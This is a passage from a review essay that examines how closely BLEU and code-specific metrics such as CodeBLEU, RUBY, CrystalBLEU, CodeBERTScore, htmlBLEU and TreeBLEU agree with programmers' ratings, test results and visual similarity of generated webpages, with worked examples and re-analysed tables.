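*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question for general programming. The code came from 12 open code models released between August 2023 and September 2024, the largest with 34 billion parameters. Two experts graded 150 translations between programming languages and 150 functions written from descriptions, each from 1 to 5. The table gives Spearman's rho with the experts' average grade.

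| | Translation | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| METEOR | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| ChrF++ | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| One expert with the other | 0.83 | 0.75 |

For generation, the text metrics agree with the experts fairly close to as well as the experts agree with each other, but for translation they agree far less. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. The generation tasks came from real software projects and depended mostly on calling the project's own helper functions correctly. The prompt named those functions, so a good answer was likely to share many tokens with the reference. The translation tasks came from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same problems in many languages. The models usually translated the original line by line, whereas the reference often solved the problem differently.

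BLEU may have done much better on translation for Tran and colleagues, with 0.58 against 0.31, because their references were ports of the code that the systems had to translate, so a faithful translation would usually resemble them. BLEU seems to agree with programmers reasonably well when there is only one natural way to write the answer, and poorly when there are many. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two studies also differ in their numbers of models, graders and languages.

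*David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) appears to include the newest models in a comparison of this kind. In the study, 11 researchers rated code by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder for 30 scenarios in Scenic, a small specialist language for describing traffic situations to a driving simulator. Edit similarity correlated with the ratings significantly more strongly than BLEU did, and combining edit similarity with a check on whether the code compiled ranked the models better still.

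Much of the code in this study didn't run. Gemini's code produced a working simulation for only 11 of the 30 scenarios and GPT-4o's for 20, and the raters saw videos only of the working simulations. A model's overall rating was an average over all 30 scenarios, so failures to run must have lowered it a lot. A single misspelt command can stop a simulation while barely changing BLEU, which would explain why the compilation check helped. But results from a rare language in which even strong models often failed to produce working code are a poor guide to how BLEU would do on Python or JavaScript.

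Work from 2026 mostly covers text about code and software designs, rather than code itself. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compared metrics with human judgements of whether AI-written review comments identified the right defects in a program. BLEU's agreement with those judgements was 0.27 on a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. *OODEval* (2026) compared metrics with instructors' grades for software designs by undergraduates, not by AI models. A metric built for such designs correlated with the grades much more strongly than BLEU did.

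One reason for the shortage is that researchers now usually run tests on generated code. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized" in code generation research. But *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation* (2025) still used the two scores to rank DeepSeek, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, and placed DeepSeek and Claude on top. No human grades support that ranking, and the results on Rosetta Code suggest that BLEU can agree rather badly with experts on translation.

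BLEU probably agrees with people even less on code from the best current models. On CoNaLa it separated a very poor model from a decent one but not the two best from each other. When most answers are correct, the remaining differences in BLEU mainly reflect style. Memorization can also inflate scores. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had to leave Codex out of the Hearthstone comparison because it reproduced the reference classes from its training data, sometimes several in a row. A copied reference gets a perfect BLEU score, so a high score on an old public benchmark may only mean that the answers were in the model's training data.

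## Do metrics designed for code agree better with programmers and with tests?

BLEU treats a program as a row of tokens, so a missing comma lowers the score as much as a missing function call. Several teams have tried to improve on it with metrics that use features of code, such as keywords, nested structure and how values pass between variables. Each team reported that its metric agreed with programmers better than BLEU did, or separated similar programs from dissimilar ones more clearly. When other researchers tested these metrics, the advantage usually shrank and sometimes disappeared.

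### How CodeBLEU works

The best known of these metrics comes from Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*. It is a weighted sum of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

The weights add up to 1, and in the team's worked examples each is 0.25. The BLEU term is the ordinary BLEU score. BLEU_weight, the keyword match, is single-token precision with the usual brevity penalty, but each keyword counts five times as much as any other token. Keywords are the programming language's reserved words, such as "return" or "int".

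Match_ast compares abstract syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest. In "return a + b", the sum hangs below the return statement, and a and b hang below the sum. Match_ast parses the output and the reference into trees and removes the leaves, which hold the names, so renaming a variable does not lower the score. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output.

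Match_df compares data flow using a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that take their value from it. After renaming the variables var_0, var_1 and so on, the program computes the share of the reference's data flows that the output reproduces. Both Match_df and the tree match divide by a count from the reference, so they penalise omissions directly, which BLEU does not. Extra code doesn't lower either score.

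In one of the team's examples, a short Java function has four faults: it converts its result to the wrong type of number, uses an undeclared variable c instead of d, writes 0.0 instead of 0, and lacks its closing brace. Its BLEU score is 75.43 and its keyword match is 74.91. It reproduces 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees (61.90%) and two of its three data flows (66.67%). CodeBLEU is the average of these four scores, 69.73. In another example, the output is correct and differs from the reference only in a variable's name. The paper reports two sets of scores for it (BLEU 75.71 and CodeBLEU 88.04 in the text, 68.14 and 83.97 in a caption), but in both, CodeBLEU is closer to the 100 that a programmer would give.

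A weighted sum can give broken code a high score, because a fatal error that only one component detects can lower the total by no more than that component's share. Ren and colleagues describe a function that should return the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU is 95.47 and its tree match is 100. The error lowers the data-flow match, but with equal weights CodeBLEU would stay above 70 even if that match were zero.

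CodeBLEU also has the same trouble with operators as BLEU. In the earlier example, the reference is "return a + b" and BLEU is computed on 1-grams and 2-grams. If a and b are the function's inputs, replacing the plus sign with another operator changes neither the tree match, which ignores leaves, nor the data-flow match, because the values of a and b still flow into the result.

| Output | Adds a and b? | BLEU | Keyword match | Tree match | Data-flow match | CodeBLEU |
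|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return a - b | no | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| return b + a | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The wrong program still scores higher. Ren and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the tree and data-flow matches (0.4 each, and 0.1 for each of the other two), but that only changes the scores to 0.94 and 0.90.

### CodeBLEU's original validation

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on three tasks: writing Java methods from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions. Ten people who knew both languages graded outputs for 50 inputs on a scale of 1 to 5. The team computed the automatic scores on 500 inputs, then correlated each system's average score with its average grade. In the table below, exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference.

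| | Writing Java | Java to C# | Fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems compared | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Tree match alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Data-flow match alone | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |

Each of these high correlations is calculated from only three or four points. Having ten judges and hundreds of outputs makes each point more precise but doesn't add points. With four points, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.26 to almost 1 for CodeBLEU's correlation of 0.977, and 0.08 to almost 1 for BLEU's 0.967. The usual formula can't give an interval for three points because it would divide by zero.

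BLEU, exact match and CodeBLEU all rank the systems in the same order as the judges on all three tasks, so rank agreement doesn't distinguish the metrics. Their correlations differ only because the points lie closer to a straight line for some metrics than for others, which matters little to someone choosing between systems. The systems were also easy to tell apart. On the translation task, they ranged from an old statistical method to human experts, whose C# code served as the fourth system.

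BLEU's reported correlation of 0.923 with grades on bug fixing looks like a mistake. The correlation is 0.982 when calculated from the paper's average BLEU scores for the three systems (90.35, 91.40 and 92.80) and their average grades (1.378, 1.545 and 2.022). The other five correlations for BLEU and CodeBLEU match the paper's averages. If the averages are right, CodeBLEU's largest advantage over BLEU doesn't exist.

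Exact match shows why these correlations are weak evidence. Its correlation of 0.999 on bug fixing is the highest in the study, although even the best system there reproduced the reference only 17.6% of the time. Ren and colleagues reasonably explain that a small bug usually has a single fix, but three systems are too few to show that exact match is a nearly perfect metric. The recommended weights also rest on little data, since the team chose them by looking at the same eleven averages. The team also showed that the differences in CodeBLEU between systems are statistically significant, which means that they would probably recur on other test questions, not that programmers would agree with them.

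The larger comparison by Evtikhiev and colleagues found almost no advantage for CodeBLEU over BLEU on one-line Python answers, and on the Hearthstone cards CodeBLEU disagreed with programmers more often than BLEU did. One-liners may be an unfair test, because a single line has a small syntax tree and often little or no data flow. The Hearthstone classes are longer, though, and there CodeBLEU disagreed with programmers because it rarely found a significant difference. The original study can't support the claim that CodeBLEU agrees with programmers better than BLEU does, and this independent comparison mostly contradicts it.

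### RUBY

Tran and colleagues found that BLEU was only loosely related to a programmer's grades of code translated from Java to C#, and proposed a different remedy, a metric called RUBY. It makes one comparison per output, using the most abstract description of the code that a program can extract.

RUBY starts by trying to build a program dependence graph, which links each part of a program to the parts whose values it uses and to the conditions that decide whether it runs. If this works for both the output and the reference, the score is

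graph similarity = 1 − edits ÷ (size of one graph + size of the other)

where "edits" is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one graph into the other. Finding the exact number can take impractically long, so the team uses an approximation. If the output is too broken for a graph, RUBY applies the same formula to syntax trees. If the output doesn't even parse, RUBY compares the tokens, as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text.

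The graph comparison solves one of BLEU's problems. The correct translation got a BLEU of only 0.4 because it used a different kind of loop, but its dependence graph is equivalent to the reference's.

The next table gives correlations with the grades for the three translation systems in the study. The numbers in brackets show how many of each system's 375 translations could be used in the comparison.

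| | mppSMT | lpSMT | GNMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.658 |
| Token edits | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.692 |
| Trees | 0.820 (292) | 0.786 (123) | 0.734 (155) |
| Graphs | 0.910 (239) | 0.823 (75) | 0.927 (128) |
| RUBY | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.764 |

Graph similarity seems to agree very well with the programmer's judgements, but it can be computed only for translations sound enough to have a graph, which was one in five for lpSMT. RUBY fell back on token edits for about two thirds of lpSMT's translations and nearly 60% of GNMT's, yet its correlations are far higher than those of token edits alone.

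The fallback may explain part of this. Two trees with the same shape and n nodes each, but with every node different, are n substitutions apart and score 1 − n/2n, or 0.5, whereas two texts of n tokens with nothing in common score 0. RUBY therefore tends to give higher scores to outputs that parse, however wrong they are. Knowing whether an output parses is useful when many don't, as with these systems, but almost useless when nearly all do.

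RUBY also had an advantage in the evaluation by Tran and colleagues. They decided on the order of graphs, trees and tokens after seeing how each correlated with the grades, then tested RUBY on grades that the same single developer gave to the same systems. Evtikhiev and colleagues found that RUBY did slightly worse than BLEU on CoNaLa.

### CrystalBLEU

Two unrelated Java programs share many n-grams because both are in Java. Aryaz Eghbali and Michael Pradel argue in *CrystalBLEU* that these trivial matches make it harder for BLEU to distinguish similar programs from programs that are merely in the same language. Their metric differs from BLEU only in leaving the most frequent n-grams in a large body of code out of both the numerator and the denominator of each precision. Bauerfeind and colleagues follow Eghbali and Pradel's advice to drop 500 n-grams, and give 100 to 1,000 as the best range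 for Java and C++. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes the dropped n-grams as common patterns and boilerplate. The useless answer that scored 48 on BLEU got most of its matches from brackets, commas and quotation marks, so CrystalBLEU would probably score it much lower.

Eghbali and Pradel report that CrystalBLEU distinguishes similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as effectively as BLEU and CodeBLEU. The measure behind this claim is "distinguishability":

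d = average score for pairs of programs that do the same thing ÷ average score for pairs that do different things

In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on solutions to 278 programming-contest problems. For Java, d was 5.96 for CrystalBLEU, 2.36 for BLEU and 1.44 for CodeBLEU. But they also found that anyone can increase d by raising every score to a power. If a metric gives pairs of the first kind 0.6 and pairs of the second kind 0.3, d is 2. Squaring the scores gives 0.36 and 0.09, so d becomes 4. Raising them to the tenth power makes d 1,024. The metric still ranks any two programs in the same order. By raising their own metric's scores to a high power, the team reached a d of 120,000. Distinguishability therefore can't show that one metric agrees with people better than another.

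A short conference summary, also titled *CrystalBLEU* (2022), says the metric keeps BLEU's high correlation with human judgement, but gives no number for it.

CrystalBLEU agreed slightly better than BLEU with the programmers' grades for CoNaLa. Zhou, Alon and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of 0.41 for CrystalBLEU and 0.37 for BLEU.

Dropping common n-grams can leave little to compare when programs are short. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, scored ten models' solutions to short Python exercises. More than half of the solutions had a CrystalBLEU of zero, even though Naik dropped only 50 n-grams. When Naik compared two models' answers to the same exercise, CrystalBLEU gave a tie 48% of the time, compared with 17% for BLEU.

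### CodeBERTScore

The metrics discussed so far all require exact matches of tokens, subtrees or data flows. CodeBERTScore, by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, allows approximate matches. It uses CodeBERT, a neural network trained to predict hidden tokens in code, which the team trained further on each of five programming languages.

The network reads the request together with the output, and then the request together with the reference. It produces an embedding for every token, which depends on the surrounding tokens as well as the token itself. The program discards the embeddings of the request and of punctuation, and computes the cosine between each remaining output token and each remaining reference token. Precision P is the average, over the output's tokens, of the cosine with the closest token in the reference. Recall R is the same average taken over the reference's tokens. The final score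 combines them, either equally or with more weight on recall:

F₁ = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F₃ = 10PR ÷ (9P + R)

This lets "math.sqrt(x)" partly match "x ** 0.5", although the two ways of writing a square root share only the x. But approximate matching can also treat code that behaves differently as similar. Another of the team's examples pairs "shutil.rmtree(folder)" with "os.rmdir(folder)" because both delete a folder. The first deletes a folder with everything in it, while the second fails unless the folder is empty, so a user who needed the first and got the second would have code that doesn't work.

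The scores also bunch together near the top of the scale. Randomly chosen, unrelated Java programs score 0.78 on average, so a raw score of 0.8 means very little. The team offers a rescaled version that sets this baseline to zero without changing the ranking of outputs.

CodeBERTScore agreed best with the CoNaLa grades, with a tau of 0.52. ChrF came next at 0.47, and CodeBLEU came last at 0.35, slightly below BLEU. Each tau compares only answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't inflate it. Excluding ties, CodeBERTScore ranks 76% of answer pairs in the same order as the programmers, compared with 69% for BLEU. Part of CodeBERTScore's lead over ChrF may come from tuning, since the team chose which network layer to use and how to combine precision and recall, while ChrF wasn't tuned.

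### Does similarity predict working code?

A metric could disagree with programmers' grades and still be useful if it predicted whether code works. The 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval compared BLEU scores for correct and incorrect solutions and, according to Naik, found that incorrect solutions can score higher than correct ones. Paul and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kulal and colleagues, which found that BLEU failed to assess correctness, and a 2021 study by Hendrycks and colleagues, which found that BLEU scores and correctness were inversely correlated.

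*CodeBERTScore* gives an example of how this happens. The task is to write a function that returns the position of an object in a list. One wrong answer returns only "true" or "false", depending on whether the object is there, but loops through the list just as the reference does. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both score it higher than a correct answer that uses a different kind of loop.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues measured how often the scores are correct by comparing each metric with test results for Codex's solutions to HumanEval exercises in four languages. The table gives Kendall's tau, which here compares working solutions with failing ones to the same exercise and ignores ties.

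| | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| ChrF | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All of the metrics contain some information about correctness, but none could safely replace running the code. CodeBERTScore picks the working solution about 78% of the time in Java and 66% in C++ and JavaScript. METEOR, a 2005 metric not designed for code, does almost as well. CodeBLEU's advantage over BLEU averages less than 0.02, far less than the variation between the three splits of the data. CrystalBLEU performs close to chance in C++.

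Naik's result for CodeBERTScore is much weaker. Across ten models, including GPT-4, and 421 exercises from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, its correlation with passing the tests was 0.16, compared with 0.19 for simple edit similarity. Much of the gap is probably because Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared solutions to the same exercise, while Naik pooled all exercises. When exercises are pooled, a failing answer to an exercise with only one natural solution can get a higher similarity score than a working answer to an exercise with many, which hides the relationship between similarity and correctness.

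Naik also found that CodeBERTScore correlated strongly with editing effort, with a tau of 0.72, but measured that effort as edit similarity to the reference, without having anyone edit the code. Dibia and colleagues found that edit similarity was only moderately related to programmers' own estimates of the effort, so Naik's result mainly shows that two ways of comparing a program with its reference agree with each other.

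The results differ for whole models. Naik gives each model's average scores and pass rates, from which one can count how many of the 45 pairs of models a metric puts in the same order as the tests do. The last column excludes two models that were easy to rank because they passed less than 3% of the exercises.

| | HumanEval, of 45 pairs | MBPP, of 45 pairs | Both, without the two weakest models, of 56 pairs |
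|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 44 | 39 | 50 |
| CodeBLEU | 39 | 41 | 46 |
| CrystalBLEU | 45 | 40 | 52 |
| ChrF | 43 | 39 | 49 |
| CodeBERTScore | 39 | 38 | 47 |

BLEU ranks these models by correctness surprisingly well, and better than CodeBLEU or CodeBERTScore does. CrystalBLEU does slightly better than BLEU even though it scores many single outputs as zero, presumably because averaging over hundreds of exercises makes up for the zeros. Differences of two or three pairs among ten models could easily be chance, but there is no sign that metrics designed for code rank these models better.

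These metrics can still make large errors when ranking models. On MBPP, GPT-4 passed 80% of the exercises and CodeQwen, an open model with 7 billion parameters, passed 62%, but CodeQwen scored higher on BLEU, CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and ChrF. Perhaps its training data contained more code in the style of the benchmark, or the benchmark itself. CodeBERTScore ranked those two correctly but made a worse mistake on HumanEval, where it gave an average score of 0.71 to a model that passed 2% of the exercises and 0.50 to one that passed 37%.

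### What tests measure and what they miss

Running tests avoids the central weakness of all these metrics, which is their dependence on how closely a solution resembles the reference. A test accepts an unusual but correct program and rejects one that nearly matches the reference but returns the wrong variable. Some of the drawbacks are practical, since someone has to write the tests, and researchers have to run generated code in an isolated environment because it can do damage.

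Tests also catch errors only in the cases they cover. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per exercise, and a wrong solution can pass all of them. An extended version, HumanEval+, has about 775 per exercise. Paul and colleagues add that tests written in advance can detect missing behaviour but not unwanted additional behaviour, such as running malicious code alongside the correct calculation.

The usual way of reporting test results can be misleading too. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k solutions passes all the tests. If a model wrote n solutions and c of them passed, the estimate is

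pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With 2 correct solutions out of 10, pass@1 is 20%, but pass@5 is 78%. A programmer who asks once and reads one answer experiences something like the 20%.

Two programs that pass the same tests can still differ greatly in how easy they are to read, check and change. A failed test also doesn't show how much work the repair would take. Some benchmarks report the share of tests passed instead of all or nothing, but this only partly helps, because a program with one missing bracket fails every test.

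In the ratings that Dibia and colleagues collected from professional programmers, passing tests was a much better guide to a solution's usefulness than failing them. Programmers rated only two of the 77 solutions that passed as less than somewhat useful. But they also found a failing function useful. It counts even and odd digits, and it failed only because it didn't handle negative numbers, which a programmer could fix by taking the absolute value.

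The team therefore combined the two kinds of evidence:

combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

where "pass" is 1 or 0. Every solution that passes gets full marks, however little it resembles the reference, and a solution that fails gets credit for being close. The correlation with usefulness rose to 0.70, from 0.62 for tests alone and 0.48 for edit similarity alone. The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of exercises, because this set has more than the usual share of cases where tests and similarity disagree, and those are the cases where a combination has most to add.

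The 0.62 for tests may be somewhat high, because the study would have drawn programmers' attention to correctness more than their ordinary work does. They could see the tests while they rated the code, and they had to judge whether it was equivalent to the reference before rating its usefulness. Those whose judgements best matched the test results could also win an extra $50 gift card.

Studies of programmers at work also suggest that test results and preferences can diverge. Naik describes RealHumanEval, a 2024 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which people programmed with help from different models. Models with better benchmark results made them more productive, but not in proportion to the benchmark gaps, and programmers' preferences didn't correlate with the models' actual performance. Ziegler and colleagues studied GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as people type, and found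 that the share of suggestions programmers accepted predicted their self-reported productivity better than other measures did. According to Paul and colleagues, that study concluded that a suggestion's usefulness as a starting point mattered most, rather than its correctness.

These findings don't make preference a better standard than tests, because a programmer can like code with a bug they haven't noticed, and RealHumanEval suggests that people aren't very good at telling which model helps them most. A failed test matters more than a good impression when deciding whether code can go into use, but the pass rate leaves out much of an assistant's value to someone who will edit its suggestions anyway.

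## Does overlap between HTML files show how alike two pages look?

Most people who visit a webpage never see its code, only the page their browser displays. BLEU compares only the code, so using it to score how webpages look assumes that similar HTML files produce similar-looking pages.

A page's HTML consists of nested elements, marked with tags such as `<div>` (a general-purpose box) or `<p>` (a paragraph). CSS rules set how elements look, including their width and colour. The browser turns the HTML into a tree with one node per element, works out which CSS rules apply to each node, calculates every element's size and position, and draws the page.

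Many different HTML files can produce pages that look the same, because tags, units and the order of settings often make no visible difference. A tiny edit can also change how the whole page looks, because one rule can apply to all of it. Si and colleagues gave both reasons for comparing screenshots instead of code in their benchmark.

### Two examples

This line of HTML draws a red square 80 pixels wide, and serves as the reference:

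`<div style="width:80px;height:80px;background:red"></div>`

Another author could write:

`<section style="background:#f00;height:5em;width:5em"></section>`

At the usual font size of 16 pixels, 5em equals 80 pixels, and #f00 is a code for red, so the browser draws exactly the same square. A third version adds one instruction to the reference:

`<div style="display:none;width:80px;height:80px;background:red"></div>`

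With `display:none`, the browser does not draw the element, so the page is blank. The table gives the n-gram precisions and BLEU for both versions, with each word, value and punctuation mark counted as one token. Neither version is shorter than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty.

| Output | Picture | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| section version | same red square | 17/22 | 9/21 | 4/20 | 1/19 | 0.24 |
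| display:none version | blank | 22/26 | 20/25 | 18/24 | 16/23 | 0.77 |

The blank page scores three times as high as the visually perfect copy. The copy scores only 0.24, and 13 of its 17 matching tokens are punctuation. On longer pages, hiding everything barely lowers BLEU. Adding the six-token rule `body{display:none}` to the CSS of a 1,000-token page blanks it but leaves BLEU at 0.99.

### htmlBLEU

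*Learning UI-to-Code Reverse Generator Using Visual Critic Without Rendering* (Soselia, Saifullah and Zhou, 2023) proposes htmlBLEU, a BLEU variant meant to penalise only differences that change how the page looks. It is based on CodeBLEU but has different components because HTML has no data flow to compare. htmlBLEU combines ordinary BLEU, a BLEU that gives more weight to important HTML keywords, a comparison of the two element trees, and a comparison of the elements' attributes (the settings inside a tag).

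Soselia and colleagues validated htmlBLEU against another automatic metric, the mean squared error between the pixels of the two screenshots. Spearman's rho with this error was 0.764 for htmlBLEU and 0.329 for BLEU. The positive signs are odd, because a good similarity score should rise as two screenshots become more alike, while the error falls. The researchers don't explain this and may have dropped the minus signs.

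They also asked 59 volunteers to compare screenshots of generated pages with the originals and rate the similarity of colour and structure from 0 to 100. They didn't correlate these ratings with the code metrics, but they published each model's averages, which can be used to calculate Spearman's rho. The simpler test set has pages with up to six shapes, and the harder one uses most kinds of HTML element. The table reverses the sign of pixel error so that higher is better.

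| | Colour, simple pages (4 models) | Structure, simple pages (4 models) | Colour, harder pages (5 models) | Structure, harder pages (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| htmlBLEU | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Pixel error | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

BLEU ranks the models almost exactly as the volunteers did for colour, but agrees less well with their ratings for structure. On the simple pages, the model that the volunteers rated highest for structure came third of four on BLEU. htmlBLEU predicts pixel error much better than BLEU but has no such advantage in predicting the human ratings, although four or five models are too few to tell which metric does better.

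These pages also suit text overlap better than real websites would. A program generated all of them at random from the same templates, and the team trained the models on its output, so the models had learned to write HTML in the same style as the references. Real websites come from thousands of developers with different habits.

### TreeBLEU

Gui, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *WebCode2M*, introduced a metric that ignores text and style altogether. TreeBLEU reduces each page to its tree of tag names and splits the tree into one-level subtrees, each consisting of an element and its direct children:

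TreeBLEU = (distinct subtrees that occur in both pages) ÷ (distinct subtrees in the reference)

Suppose the reference's `html` element contains a `body`, which contains a list (`ul`) of three items (`li`), each with a link (`a`). The reference then has four distinct subtrees: html with body, body with ul, ul with three li, and li with a. An output that leaves out one item matches three of them and scores 0.75. An output that keeps all three items but wraps the list in an extra `div` also scores 0.75, although the `div` may not change how the page looks.

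TreeBLEU ignores attributes, so the hidden square from the earlier example gets a perfect score. The `section` version looks identical but gets only 0.5 if each square sits directly in the page's body.

Gui and colleagues report no test of TreeBLEU against human ratings, and in their results it often disagrees with the visual metrics. On short pages, their own model, WebCoder, scored 0.35 on TreeBLEU to GPT-4o's 0.15, but GPT-4o scored higher on CLIP similarity (0.77 to 0.73) and on a measure that compares matching page elements (0.85 to 0.78). WebCoder probably did better on TreeBLEU because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages and had gone through the same clean-up, so it could learn which tags those pages tend to use. GPT-4o had to guess details that a screenshot doesn't show, such as whether the author used a `div` or a `section`.

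### BLEU in recent webpage studies

Researchers still use BLEU to score generated HTML. Wu and colleagues report that LayoutCoder beat the strongest baseline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to revise its own work, by an average of 10.14 BLEU points out of 100. About four fifths of that lead comes from one of the three test sets, a sample of the world's most visited websites, where LayoutCoder scored 26.07 and Claude scored 1.95.

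The brevity penalty may explain much of this gap. An output a quarter as long as its reference can't score above 5, however accurate it is. Wu and colleagues show that GPT-4o sometimes wrote simplified code for complex pages. Other general models may do the same. LayoutCoder generates a page in pieces and joins them, which makes it easier to produce long files.

All nine rival systems had BLEU scores below 3 on every test set, and differences between scores this low seem to mean little. On newly registered websites, pix2code, a 2018 model that covers only five types of component, beat Claude on BLEU by 2.47 to 2.45, but it had the lowest CLIP similarity of all ten systems.

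The human ratings in the study support BLEU more strongly. Raters preferred LayoutCoder to Claude on all three test sets, and LayoutCoder also had the higher BLEU score on each. This was true even on the pages from Si and colleagues' benchmark, where CLIP similarity was slightly higher for Claude (82.74 against 81.58). But the raters compared only these two systems, so their preferences are little evidence of whether BLEU would match human rankings of others. Wu and colleagues also warn that BLEU and CLIP similarity may miss important aspects of the task.

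Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EfficientUICoder*, also used BLEU to test their method for speeding up webpage generation. They considered comparing embeddings from CodeBERT, the network behind CodeBERTScore, but rejected this partly because CodeBERT was trained on six programming languages that don't include HTML or CSS. It also reads at most 512 tokens, while a generated page typically has thousands. *PSD2Code* (2025), which describes a system for turning design files into webpage code, did use CodeBERT similarity, along with CodeBLEU.

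BLEU scores from different webpage studies aren't comparable. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues report a BLEU of 0.17 for LLaVA-1.6 7B, a small open model. On the same benchmark, Claude's score in the LayoutCoder study is equivalent to 0.027, even though Claude's pages were much closer to the originals on CLIP similarity (0.83, against 0.69 for LLaVA's). The two teams probably cleaned or tokenized the code differently.

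Five annotators with web development experience also compared pages for *EfficientUICoder*, and the team says these preferences confirm the automatic metrics. But the paper gives no correlation for BLEU, and its metrics don't always agree with each other. With the larger LLaVA model, for example, the new method lowered BLEU from 0.29 to 0.25 and raised CLIP similarity from 0.73 to 0.79, though neither change was statistically significant.

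None of these teams calculated a correlation between BLEU on HTML and human ratings of the pages, and there may be no published figure. The best available evidence is a few model averages from Soselia and colleagues and one pair of systems from Wu and colleagues, far less than there is on BLEU for ordinary code.

### Rewriting the reference

The code of a real website can also be a poor reference. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DOne*, decided against comparing generated pages with the original source files. Developers often obfuscate their code before publishing it, frameworks such as React add wrapper elements, and CSS rules stay in the files after they stop having any effect. A model that writes clean code for the same design would differ from such a reference in almost every line.

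The team therefore made new reference files for 50 pages. One AI model described the layout, text and elements of each screenshot, a second wrote clean HTML from the description, and people checked that the result looked like the original. But BLEU scores computed against these files would measure similarity to the second model's coding style. Huang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the text, position, size and colour of elements as the browser displays them, regardless of how the code produces them.

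### What screenshots hide

Two pages can look the same and differ greatly in how easy they are to maintain. If a shop's page shows 40 products, a developer can define the product card once and reuse it, or paste the same code 40 times. Visitors see no difference, but if the code was pasted, a developer who wants to move the price on the card has to edit all 40 copies.

*ComUICoder* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of duplication on 150 pages from 40 complex websites. Its "repetitive ratio" is the share of lines of code that contain duplicate elements. The table compares a plain prompt, a prompt that asks for reusable components, and two systems that split the page into parts (DCGen and the paper's own ComUICoder).

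| | CLIP similarity | TreeBLEU | Repetitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.81 | 0.34 | 22.8% |
| Component prompt | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.5% |
| DCGen | 0.82 | 0.39 | 48.5% |
| ComUICoder | 0.83 | 0.40 | 2.1% |

CLIP similarity barely distinguishes the four methods, even though their repetitive ratios range from almost zero to nearly half of the code. TreeBLEU doesn't detect the duplication either, because it counts each distinct subtree only once and ignores anything extra in the output. Ordinary BLEU could even give duplicated code a higher score. If the reference writes out all 40 cards, a file that defines the card once is much shorter and gets a large brevity penalty.

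A screenshot can also hide redundant CSS, since repeating a rule usually doesn't change how the page looks. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues had an expert check the small LLaVA model's code for 484 pages. The expert found redundant code in 148 of them, and in 47 of those the problem was repeated CSS.

Measures like the repetitive ratio need no reference, but it isn't clear how closely they match developers' opinions. LayoutCoder had the highest repetitive ratio of the systems Xiao, Qin and colleagues tested, at 57%. Yet the raters in the LayoutCoder study gave its code 4.23 out of 5 for usability on popular websites, compared with 1.75 for Claude's. Those raters saw the pages next to the code, so the better-looking pages may have influenced them. They also didn't have to change the code, which is when duplication mainly causes trouble.

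## Does CLIP similarity rank generated pages as people do?

Most researchers judge whether a generated page looks right by comparing screenshots instead of code. Si and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with the Design2Code benchmark, and others still follow it. *AesCode* (2026), which trains models to write better-looking pages, reports all five of the benchmark's metrics. *UIPress* (2026), which speeds up page generation by compressing the input screenshot, reports CLIP similarity on the benchmark's pages with bootstrap confidence intervals, but these intervals don't show whether people would agree with the scores. The main evidence on that comes from Design2Code's own human study.

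### Design2Code's five metrics

CLIP similarity is the benchmark's overall measure of appearance. The scoring program paints over all text before computing the embeddings, so Si and colleagues added four element-matching metrics for the text.

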